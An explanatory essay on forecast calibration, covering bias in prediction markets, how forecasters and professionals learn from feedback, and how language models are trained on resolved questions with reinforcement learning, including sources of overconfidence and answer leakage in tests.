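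A good record could also mislead a seller of 5-cent contracts. Even if the contracts won exactly 5% of the time, she would have a 36% chance of winning 20 independent bets in a row. Arbital gives a similar warning about people who steadily make money selling options, since one bad outcome may wipe out all their gains.

The markets are often too small to interest a professional investor. Half of the contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied had less than $9,000 each staked on them, so a 1% return on all the money in one of them would be less than $90. Still, people who posted their own offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. Since many contracts end within days, someone who could reinvest repeatedly might earn a large annual return. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that small markets, risk and ignorance of the bias have put investors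 off. If ignorance was the main reason, the bias should shrink now that their results are public.

For longer contracts, some of the apparent bias may be a reward for waiting. For months in 2025, traders on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that Jesus Christ would not return that year. Read as a probability, this price implies a 4% chance that he would. But as Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out, a buyer would earn only 4.2% after locking up money for most of the year. They therefore treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for delay:

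price = probability × D(τ)

where τ is the time until the contract pays and D(τ) is what a certain dollar at that time is worth today. They estimated D from the highest prices that nearly certain contracts reached at each distance from payment. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the average gap between outcome and price grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days of waiting. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this growth.

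The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too, because the prices used to estimate D may still include some doubt about the outcome. The sample also leaves out markets where a nearly certain outcome later reversed sharply. This removes some of the favourites that lost, which makes high prices look too low. The discount can't explain most of the bias on Kalshi in the last ten days, when waiting at 4% a year costs only a tenth of a cent per dollar.

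### Do professional forecasters learn from their errors?

Economic forecasters don't have traders correcting their numbers, but they soon see the outcomes. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression tests whether their errors depend on the forecast itself. In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed testing whether one revision to a forecast predicts the next, which it shouldn't. Suppose someone forecasts next year's inflation every month. If she can tell that she will raise her forecast again next month, she should raise it now. Nordhaus found that revisions often continued in the same direction, as if forecasters took in news too slowly.

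Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) tested whether revisions also predict errors:

outcome − forecast = c + β·(forecast − previous forecast) + ε

The estimate of β was about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast in a long-running survey of US professionals. So when the average forecast rose by half a point, inflation turned out, on average, about 0.6 points higher than the new forecast. If the average forecast moves only a fraction G of the distance that the news justifies, a fraction 1 − G remains as error, and β = (1 − G)/G. A β of 1.2 gives a G of about 0.45, so the average forecast moved slightly less than half as far as the news justified.

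Each forecaster may still have used her own information efficiently. Suppose inflation is about to rise by 1 point, and each forecaster sees a different signal of the rise. If the signals are so noisy that the best response is to raise the forecast by half the rise the signal shows, the average forecast rises by only half a point. Averaging cancels the noise in the signals but leaves the forecast half a point too low. An observer who sees all the forecasts can therefore predict an error that no individual forecaster could.

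Tests of individual forecasters give mixed results. Michael Keane and David Runkle (1990) could not reject the hypothesis that individual professionals' inflation forecasts were unbiased and efficient. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2020) studied a wider range of economic series and found that individuals usually overreacted. When a forecaster raised her own forecast, she tended to raise it too far, even though the average across forecasters moved too little.

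Some of these errors may be predictable only in hindsight. Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2024) showed that forecasters who learn correctly from data, but start out unsure about slow long-run changes, can make errors with the same patterns. After decades of falling interest rates, an economist can see that earlier forecasts were repeatedly too high, but forecasters at the time didn't have that record. The regression therefore doesn't prove that they ignored anything they could have known.

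Markets may do better than these forecasters and still have a predictable bias. *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a February 2026 Federal Reserve report that found that prediction markets had significant advantages over traditional tools for forecasting the economy. But in Bürgi and colleagues' data, Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics had the same bias (ψ = 0.034) as its contracts overall.

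### Wrong prices that nobody can exploit

A price can be far from the outcome without being biased. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) picks out 19 heavily traded Polymarket contracts whose prices a week before the end were on average 55 cents away from their payouts. But the study chose these contracts partly because their errors were large, so those errors don't show that the prices were biased.

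A price can also have a predictable bias that nobody can profit from. The argument that bettors can profit from predictable errors assumes they can buy or sell at the forecast price without costs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital entry, gives housing as an example in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Someone who knows that houses in a city are too expensive can refuse to buy one, but she usually has no way to bet against them, so her knowledge does little to lower the price. If the houses were too cheap, she could at least buy some.

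Arbital also describes companies that continue with a mistake for years, although many investors know about it. The share price often rises as soon as the company fires the chief executive responsible. Suppose a company's shares are worth $80 under its current chief executive and $100 under a better one, and there is a 10% chance that the board will replace him. A fair price is $82. An investor who knows this can't expect a profit from buying at $82, even though each share would be worth $20 more under the better chief executive. The price can therefore be an efficient estimate of the company's value even when the company is run badly.

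To profit from correcting the mistake, she would need enough control to replace the chief executive, but shareholders who expected her to succeed would want nearly $100 for their shares. Some investors do buy large stakes and push for changes, so such mistakes are sometimes corrected. A jump in the share price after the dismissal is also weak evidence that investors already knew about the mistake, because they may be reacting to news, such as that the board is finally willing to act.

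Defenders of the efficient-market hypothesis can reply that it rules out only profits that remain after costs and a fair reward for risk. Much of the evidence from prediction markets is compatible with this. But someone who only reads the price doesn't pay those costs. If 5-cent contracts win 4% of the time, she can use 4% as her forecast without putting up 95 cents to bet against one or paying a fee. The market is inefficient relative to her, even if no trader can make money from the error.

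The correction has to come from the right domain. Under Le's slopes, a correction learned from political contracts a few days before the outcome would turn a price of 70 cents into a probability of 83%. That probability would be 19 points too high for a weather contract in its last hour.

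## How well calibrated do people become with feedback in one field?

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who became calibrated through experience. They learn of an outcome every day, while an economist who forecasts inflation every quarter learns of only four a year. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, conclude that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In Chicago, where forecasters gave well over 15,000 probabilities of rain in the four years to June 1976, the frequency of rain was close to the forecast probability at almost every level.

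Few other people are this well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, but the ranges were too narrow and missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters' temperature ranges did not have this problem, but the reviewers thought it unclear whether training, experience, special instructions or something about temperature itself explained the difference. They wrote only that one might assume that daily practice accounts for the forecasters' success with rain.

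### Bridge players and geologists

In the card game bridge, the pair that wins the auction must then take a certain number of tricks, which is called making the contract. The players know within minutes whether the contract was made. Gideon Keren (1987) asked tournament players for the probability that each contract would be made. The experts' probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, but the amateurs were overconfident.

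Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study with 190 amateurs, who made 2,318 predictions at four tournaments in Warsaw. Contracts that players considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 75% for those they considered certain or almost certain. Players trying to defeat the contract gave much the same probabilities as players trying to make it, so wishful thinking does not explain these errors.

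The amateurs may have had no reason to think hard about their predictions, so Krawczyk and Wilamowski offered some of them money for accuracy. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 złoty each (about 46 euros), depending on their Brier scores. At the other two, three players each received 100 złoty however well they had predicted. Paying for accuracy did not reduce errors, but the test was weak because everyone at a tournament had the same incentive, so it compared only two tournaments with two others.

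The study also measured errors in ways that can miss an improvement in calibration. It used the average error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the average absolute error, which rewards exaggeration because it is not a proper scoring rule.

Bridge players can also stay overconfident about their own results despite regular feedback. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their result for each session and learned the actual result afterwards. Their predictions remained too high, even though they knew how good they were relative to other players and remembered their past results without bias.

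The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell is a popular example of successful training, described in J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker's *Managing Overconfidence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992). In the early 1970s, Shell worried that its young geologists were too confident about finding oil or gas, which was costing it millions of dollars in dry wells. It gave them details of past wells, asked for probabilities, and then told them what the drilling had found. Afterwards, about four in ten wells reportedly produced oil when the geologists gave a 40% chance.

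This is an anecdote, and none of the article's 27 notes refers to a study of the training. Without the number of wells, we can't tell how strong the match is as evidence of calibration. If Shell had drilled only ten wells with a forecast of 40%, and the true chance was 20%, there would still have been a 12% chance that at least four produced oil. The geologists might also have improved with experience alone, so a proper test would need a comparison group that wasn't trained.

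### Where experience was not enough

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published 1981) found in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* that physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia overestimated the chance that the patients had it. Yet the physicians appeared to take proper account of how common pneumonia was, and they recognised which symptoms were better evidence of it. They were therefore better at distinguishing more likely cases from less likely ones than their inflated probabilities suggest. A correction such as Platt scaling could have lowered the probabilities without changing the order of the patients.

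Physicians may overstate the probability of pneumonia because missing a case is a worse mistake than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A physician who raises her stated probability to justify the X-ray may keep doing so however many healthy patients she sees.

The oil industry has had decades to learn from its errors. Duane McVay, a petroleum engineer at Texas A&M University, writes in an article for the Society of Petroleum Engineers that as early as 1976 a colleague described the industry's habit of underestimating uncertainty, and that the problem remained about forty years later. He cites an estimate that, over 15 years, the average oil or gas development delivered only 60% of the value planners had promised. In his own model, moderate overconfidence and optimism make a company's projects worth 30% to 35% less than the company expected.

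Some of this shortfall could occur even if engineers were not optimists. Suppose ten projects are each worth $100 million, and the engineers' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it will expect about $131 million on average and get $100 million. The estimates are still miscalibrated, because projects with high estimates are worth less than estimated. But the engineers should correct them by moving them closer to the average, rather than lowering them all.

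The companies learned how much oil their wells produced, but according to McVay they rarely compared the results with their forecasts. Thousands of the society's papers mention uncertainty or risk, but very few mention such comparisons. Many companies made single estimates without probabilities. Some results took decades, and by then the forecasters had often changed jobs. McVay thinks incentives mattered most, because engineers who promised more oil at a lower cost were more likely to get their projects approved. The industry's long record of overconfidence is weak evidence that people can't learn from outcomes, because few of its forecasters tried to.

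### Which feedback helps

A forecaster gets outcome feedback when she learns only whether each event happened. To learn about her calibration from it, she has to remember every probability she gave and keep count of the outcomes. With performance feedback, she receives a summary of her results, for example that 65% of the events she gave an 80% chance happened.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback. People made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions, and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback compared their probabilities with the observed frequencies. Resolution feedback showed how well their forecasts sorted the games into groups with different observed frequencies. Covariance feedback showed how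 their probabilities varied with the outcomes, for instance how much higher they were for events that happened than for those that did not.

Only calibration feedback clearly improved people's calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other two kinds of feedback were hardly more effective.

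People who received calibration feedback began to use fewer different probabilities, which could account for some of their apparent improvement because it can lower a measured calibration score by itself. For example, if a perfectly calibrated person makes 55 forecasts using 20 different probabilities v, and v(1 − v) averages 0.2 across those probabilities, chance alone gives her an expected calibration score of 0.073. If she uses only ten probabilities with the same average, her expected score falls to 0.036. But people who received resolution feedback also began to use fewer probabilities, without a similar improvement, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

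*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reviews other studies that found outcome feedback does improve calibration. In one of them, adding performance feedback brought no further benefit. The disagreement between studies may be partly about what counts as outcome feedback. Kelly and Mandel include a person's total score, which can reveal overconfidence. For example, someone who said she was 80% sure of every answer can see that she was overconfident if she got 13 out of 20 right.

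Performance feedback can teach a person about her confidence, but not about the subject she is judging. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separated these two kinds of learning in an experiment with 84 students who knew little about art history. Each student saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. After training, they did the same with 100 new slides.

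The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. In one group, each student received a chart of her calibration and spent a few minutes discussing it with an experimenter, who warned her against giving extreme probabilities when they were not justified. Another group attended a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. In the table, overconfidence is the average probability that students gave to the period they thought more likely, minus the percentage they got right.

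| Before → after | Calibration chart | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Correct, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Correct, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
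| Brier score, easy slides | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

The chart reduced overconfidence but did not help students tell the periods apart. The lecture helped them do this on the hard slides, but on the easy slides any difference between their improvement and the untrained group's was within the range of chance. The lecture raised their average confidence by about 15 points on both kinds of slide. The share they got right rose by 14 points on the hard slides but only 7 on the easy ones, where they overestimated how much the lecture had helped.

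Even so, the lecture lowered the Brier score at least as much as the chart did. Forecasters who want accuracy may therefore gain more from studying the subject than from studying their own confidence.

The students who received charts do not seem to have learned when to be less confident. They lowered their average confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, which still left them about 11 points too confident on the hard slides and slightly underconfident on the easy ones. Their calibration score on the hard slides fell from 0.095 to 0.067, but not reliably more than the untrained group's did. A perfectly calibrated student who used the whole scale would score 0.033 on average with 50 slides and probabilities in steps of 10%, so about half of the 0.067 could be chance.

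The second test came right after the training, while students still had their charts, so the experiment did not measure how long the improvement would last.

### Courses for analysts and forecasters

Kelly and Mandel tested a longer course on seventy Canadian intelligence analysts, who give probabilities at work. The commercial online course takes three to four hours and includes six calibration tests on general knowledge, with feedback on each. It also teaches people to check a stated probability by imagining two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer is right, and the other pays $1,000 with the stated probability. Someone who prefers the bet on her answer should raise her probability, and someone who prefers the other bet should lower it.

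The analysts were tested before the course and again about two days after it, on average. Each time, they answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of large cities and said how sure they were. They also gave ranges for 20 other city populations, and were supposed to be 90% sure that each range contained the true value. Averaged over both tests, only 56% of the ranges did, so the analysts were overconfident. They were underconfident on the true-or-false questions, where they were right 12 percentage points more often than their confidence implied.

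After the course, the analysts' ranges were better calibrated by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05), which psychologists usually consider a large improvement. But the analysts became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions (d = 0.37). Averaged across the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this average overstates their calibration because it combines ranges that were too narrow with answers that were too cautious.

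Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging how confident to be. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The course material also encouraged lower confidence, because it focused on overconfidence and had analysts imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, but not imagine that it was right. Lowering confidence is a problem if analysts are already too cautious in their work. Kelly and Mandel cite a study of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts that were underconfident, and a course like this might have made their calibration worse.

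The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test a second time. It also compared analysts' average confidence with their share of correct answers, which can hide miscalibration at particular levels of confidence. The opposite results on the two tasks are still hard to explain by practice alone, and a test that used only ranges would have missed the problem.

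The best evidence over longer periods comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. It competed in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each with 100 to 150 questions over eight to eleven months. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to either a training course of less than an hour or no training, and kept nearly all returning volunteers in the same group the next year.

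The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's. If the untrained group had scored 0.30, the trained group would have scored between about 0.27 and 0.28. This improvement may not have come from better calibration, because the course also advised people to find out how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could.

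Forecasters who practised more also did better, whether or not they had taken the course. But they chose how many questions to answer, and the keenest may have done well for other reasons, so the evidence for practice is weaker than the evidence for training.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) measures calibration directly, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions from the first three tournaments. Forecasters were overconfident by only 3%, mostly because of their most confident forecasts. As an event approached and more information arrived, their confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and trained forecasters who also shared information in online teams were overconfident by only 1%.

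These figures are less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because an average of more than 1,400 forecasts depended on the outcome of each question. Even if the 344 questions had counted equally, the overall figure could have had a standard error of up to 2.7 points, almost as large as the overconfidence. The comparison between trained and untrained forecasters is more reliable, because both groups faced the same questions and a surprising outcome would have hurt both.

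### What the successes have in common

People seem to become calibrated when they see many similar cases, state their probabilities, learn the outcomes soon and without ambiguity, and keep a record that compares their probabilities with the outcomes. Weather forecasters have all of these advantages. The oil companies that McVay describes often had none, since their outcomes took years, many of their estimates had no probabilities, and few people reviewed past estimates. Kelly and Mandel note that racetrack bettors, another well-calibrated group, also get prompt feedback.

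Only some of these conditions have experimental support. Benson and Önkal's results support keeping a record. People who saw a summary of their calibration improved, while people who saw only the outcomes hardly did. Stone and Opel also found that a summary reduced overconfidence, at least for the next half hour. The Good Judgment Project showed that a short course can help for months, but the course had several parts, and Chang and colleagues did not determine which parts worked.

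The other conditions come from comparing professions, which differ in many ways. For example, weather forecasters can consult statistical forecasts, and their pay doesn't depend on whether it rains. None of the studies above randomly assigned forecasters to learn outcomes quickly or after a delay.

Bridge makes a better comparison than weather and oil, because experts and amateurs play the same game and see outcomes equally quickly. The amateurs were still badly calibrated, so quick and clear outcomes cannot be enough. It also seems that people can become well calibrated without stating probabilities in everyday practice. Krawczyk and Wilamowski say that players rarely put a number on their chances, yet Keren's experts were well calibrated when he asked for one. They may have learned from the scoring, which penalises bidding too much or too little. Or perhaps people who judge their chances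 well are more likely to become experts.

Moore and colleagues compare the Good Judgment Project's volunteer political forecasters with the experts in an earlier long-term study by Philip Tetlock. Those experts were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own speciality. They had no training in probability, no rewards for accuracy and no prompt, clear feedback. The volunteers had feedback and carefully worded questions, and even those without training or teams were only slightly overconfident. But the project changed all these conditions at once and randomised only the training and the teams, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from feedback.

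Arithmetic gives at least one reason to think the number of cases matters. If events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 65% of the time, she needs about 40 such forecasts before the gap is twice its standard error. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day, spread evenly over ten probabilities, will have 40 at each probability in a little over a year. An engineer who makes ten forecasts a year, spread the same way, will need 40 years, plus the time it takes to drill the last wells. She could learn sooner that she is overconfident in general by pooling all her forecasts, but with only that to go on, she would lower her confidence everywhere, including where it was already right.

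## How well calibrated do language models become when trained on resolved questions?

An engineer who makes ten forecasts a year may need decades to find out how well calibrated she is. Researchers can train a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, on 50,000 forecasting questions in about five days using eight processors. They don't have to wait for the outcomes because they can use questions about past events, provided that no text the model has been given reveals the answers.

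### The training loop

In the training procedure from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a question about an event, along with news articles published before a chosen past date. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability. A second model, which can read later news but never sees the forecast, determines whether the event happened. A proper scoring rule then scores the forecast, and an algorithm adjusts the forecasting model to make reasoning that scored well more likely.

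Learning from scores in this way is a form of reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), or a variant of it. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the score is minus the squared error. The table shows how far each attempt lands above or below the group's average:

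| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average, if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 70% | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 90% | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |

When a single event happens, the algorithm favours reasoning that led to a forecast of 90% over reasoning that led to 70%. Over many similar questions where the true chance is 70%, it favours forecasts of 70% most, although it never receives the true chance.

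Unlike recalibration, this kind of training can also change how the model weighs evidence, so it can improve refinement as well as calibration.

### Before and after training

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes instead of how to forecast. They then tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

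*Future-as-Label* trained a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on only 5,120 questions, all generated from news. One test used 500 more questions of the same kind, and the other used 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Both experiments come from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training questions, so it was testing its own product.

The last column below shows roughly how much calibration error a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have by chance on the same number of questions, spread evenly over ten bins.

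| Model and test | Brier score | Calibration error (points) | Chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 8.9 → 6.2 | 3 |
| 32 billion, Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 21.8 → 10.4 | 6 |
| 32 billion, generated questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 17.3 → 6.0 | 5 |

The trained model's calibration error on the generated questions was therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show, but these questions came from the same procedure as the training questions. On the Metaculus questions, some real miscalibration probably remained.

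The 14-billion-parameter model's result combines seven forecasts per question, which by itself improves accuracy. The best single forecast after training on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199, so the last 0.009 of the improvement came from combining forecasts and adding generated questions. The 32-billion-parameter model made one forecast per question. Taking the median of seven forecasts from its untrained version improved the Brier score on Metaculus only from 0.247 to 0.239.

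We can estimate how much of each improvement in Brier score came from calibration. If the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies were about the same size in every bin, the calibration part of the score would be the square of the calibration error. On Metaculus, that part would have fallen from 0.047 to 0.011, about half of the total improvement. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it would have fallen from 0.008 to 0.004, which is 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement. Unequal gaps would make the calibration part larger, but much of the improvement in both experiments probably came from telling likely events from unlikely ones.

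### Open questions and active searching

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For each open-ended question, the model gives one answer and the probability q that it is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Higher scores are better, and a model that always gives a probability of 0% scores zero.

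This rule rewards honest confidence but offers little reward for attempting hard questions. A correct answer with a stated probability of 5% earns only about 0.1. Trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Since the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, the model still scores best by stating its honest confidence.

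A smaller training run on 20,000 open questions raised the share of correct answers on 207 validation questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. Always claiming zero confidence would score 0, slightly better than the model did before training. The full version, OpenForecaster, outscored a model with 120 billion parameters on 302 later questions. Its calibration also improved on three sets of factual and exam questions unrelated to forecasting.

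Better forecasts were not always more coherent. Chandak and colleagues checked whether someone could exploit contradictions between the model's probabilities for related events. These contradictions fell by 15% overall but grew by 46% between the probabilities of an event and its opposite. Scoring each question separately doesn't penalise a model for giving both a 60% probability.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to search for its own evidence, whereas the model in the experiments above was given its articles. The researchers had only 1,028 resolved events, but they asked about each one on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so a yes-or-no question scores twice as high as on the usual scale. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events,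 where equal probabilities for every answer would have scored 0.771. On a second set, FutureX, it fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

Ye and colleagues then tested finding evidence separately from using it. They gave the articles that the trained and untrained models had found to several models that couldn't search. Each of these models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. When the trained and untrained models were given identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which includes calibration but also judging which answer the evidence supports.

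Training on forecasts of the same event from several dates, rather than one, also improved the score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gain on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates add no new outcomes, so a surprising outcome affects all of an event's forecasts at once.

The improvements don't always carry over to a new setting. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to their own model, its score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other events. The model had learned from ready-made articles, and it searched less than before training, which may explain the result.

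### How a training algorithm can cause overconfidence

Standard GRPO also divides each attempt's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this step makes overconfident forecasts look better than they are.

In the example with four attempts, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.18 if the event happens and 0.27 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lessons from events that don't happen more than the lessons from those that do. It therefore has nearly the same effect as making the event more common. Write q for the true chance, and σ₁ and σ₀ for the standard deviations when the event happens and when it doesn't. A formula from Ye and colleagues, simplified for a yes-or-no question and many attempts, gives the probability that the algorithm will push the model towards:

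target = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

If the true chance is 70%, the target is 78%. If the model then starts to forecast 70% and 90% equally often, the standard deviations become 0.04 and 0.16, and the target rises to 90%.

Once the attempts lie close together, around some probability p, the ratio σ₁/σ₀ is approximately (1 − p)/p for any smooth proper scoring rule. In terms of odds, the formula then becomes

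odds of the target = true odds × odds of the model's current forecast

Training pushes a model that correctly forecasts 70% towards 84%, and from there towards 93%. The target is higher than the current forecast whenever the event's true chance is above 50%, and lower whenever it is below 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a very simple model that could predict any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. When training included dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the model ended up predicting 99% for every category with a probability above one half and 1% for every other category. Removing that division reduced the calibration error from 24 points to 0.2.

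They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether switching off one gene would strongly affect a certain group of others, using outcomes from laboratory experiments on cells. The calibration error was 29 points when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 3.6 points when it didn't. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Two other common training algorithms, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models.

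Turtel and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real events. With the division, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 8% without it. Without the division, however, some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for this.

With more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it made them too extreme, and calibration worsened as training went on, while the share of correct top answers stayed about the same. All of these models learned from proper scoring rules, but such rules reward honest probabilities only when the algorithm optimizes the expected score, and the division makes it optimize something else.

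### Reading the model's internal states

A language model can still be overconfident after training on forecasting outcomes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way. Its answers were right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%.

The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers the model computes internally as input, to predict whether each answer would be right. On 302 new questions with ten attempts each, the probe's calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on sports news and on a news source absent from its training questions, though its error on that source was 14 points.

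This doesn't prove that the model's internal states held information missing from its stated confidence. The probe and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, scoring 0.756 and 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe had also been trained on resolved questions to recognize which internal states go with correct answers, while the stated confidence had received no such correction. Applying isotonic regression to the stated confidence on those questions, which would turn 93% into about 70%, might have worked just as well.

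Two larger models with no special training in forecasting provide better evidence. In one, the probe separated right from wrong answers clearly better than the stated confidence did (0.783 compared with 0.691). Adjusting the stated probabilities without changing their order could not have produced this improvement. The advantage remained when the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. In the other model, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

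Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with after-the-fact corrections on competition mathematics problems. For a model already trained to state its confidence, isotonic regression gave a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 12.5 points compared with 14.3. For a model without such training, the probe's error was 8.3 points and the best correction's was 27. Whether correcting a model's stated confidence is enough therefore seems to depend on how informative that confidence already is.

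A model's written reasoning may have little effect on its confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer immediately, its confidence was almost the same as after a full chain of reasoning, and it gave its usual answer on two thirds of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

### When the answer leaks into the test

When a language model forecasts a past event, such as last year's election, its training text may already include reports of the outcome. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. They use the term feature leakage when the information supplied with the question comes from after the forecast date.

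A small leak of answers can make a model look more skilled than it is. If a model with a Brier score of 0.215 without any leaked answers had access to the answers to one question in ten and used them perfectly, its score would fall to 0.194. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement Turtel and colleagues reported for their 14-billion-parameter model.

To avoid parametric leakage, researchers test a model on events that happened after its training text ends. But developers don't always publish this cutoff date. Chandak and colleagues' base model gave inconsistent answers when they asked for its cutoff, so they tested it only on events after its release in April 2025.

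Feature leakage is harder to rule out. A search engine can return an article under its original date even though someone has since added the result. A question's wording can also give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting. They rewrote or removed the questions that contained the answer, used fixed monthly copies of the news, and excluded articles from the last month before each outcome.

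Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. Suppose a test includes only questions that have already been resolved, and one asks whether a minister will resign before the end of next year. The answer must be yes, because the question can't resolve to no until the deadline passes. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose original deadline had passed. They also used another model to find and exclude questions whose news stories revealed too much.

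Leakage matters less when researchers compare a model before and after training, because both versions receive the same articles. The comparison can still be misleading if the model learns during training to use leaks better. Leakage is a bigger problem in comparisons with people, because people who forecast at the time had no access to later reports.

### Live tests, crowds and markets

A live test avoids leakage by recording forecasts of events that haven't happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. ForecastBench and FutureX both keep adding new questions about future events. According to Xu and colleagues, such benchmarks compare models with experts and prediction markets. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on a continuous stream of live questions, rewarding them once the outcomes are known.

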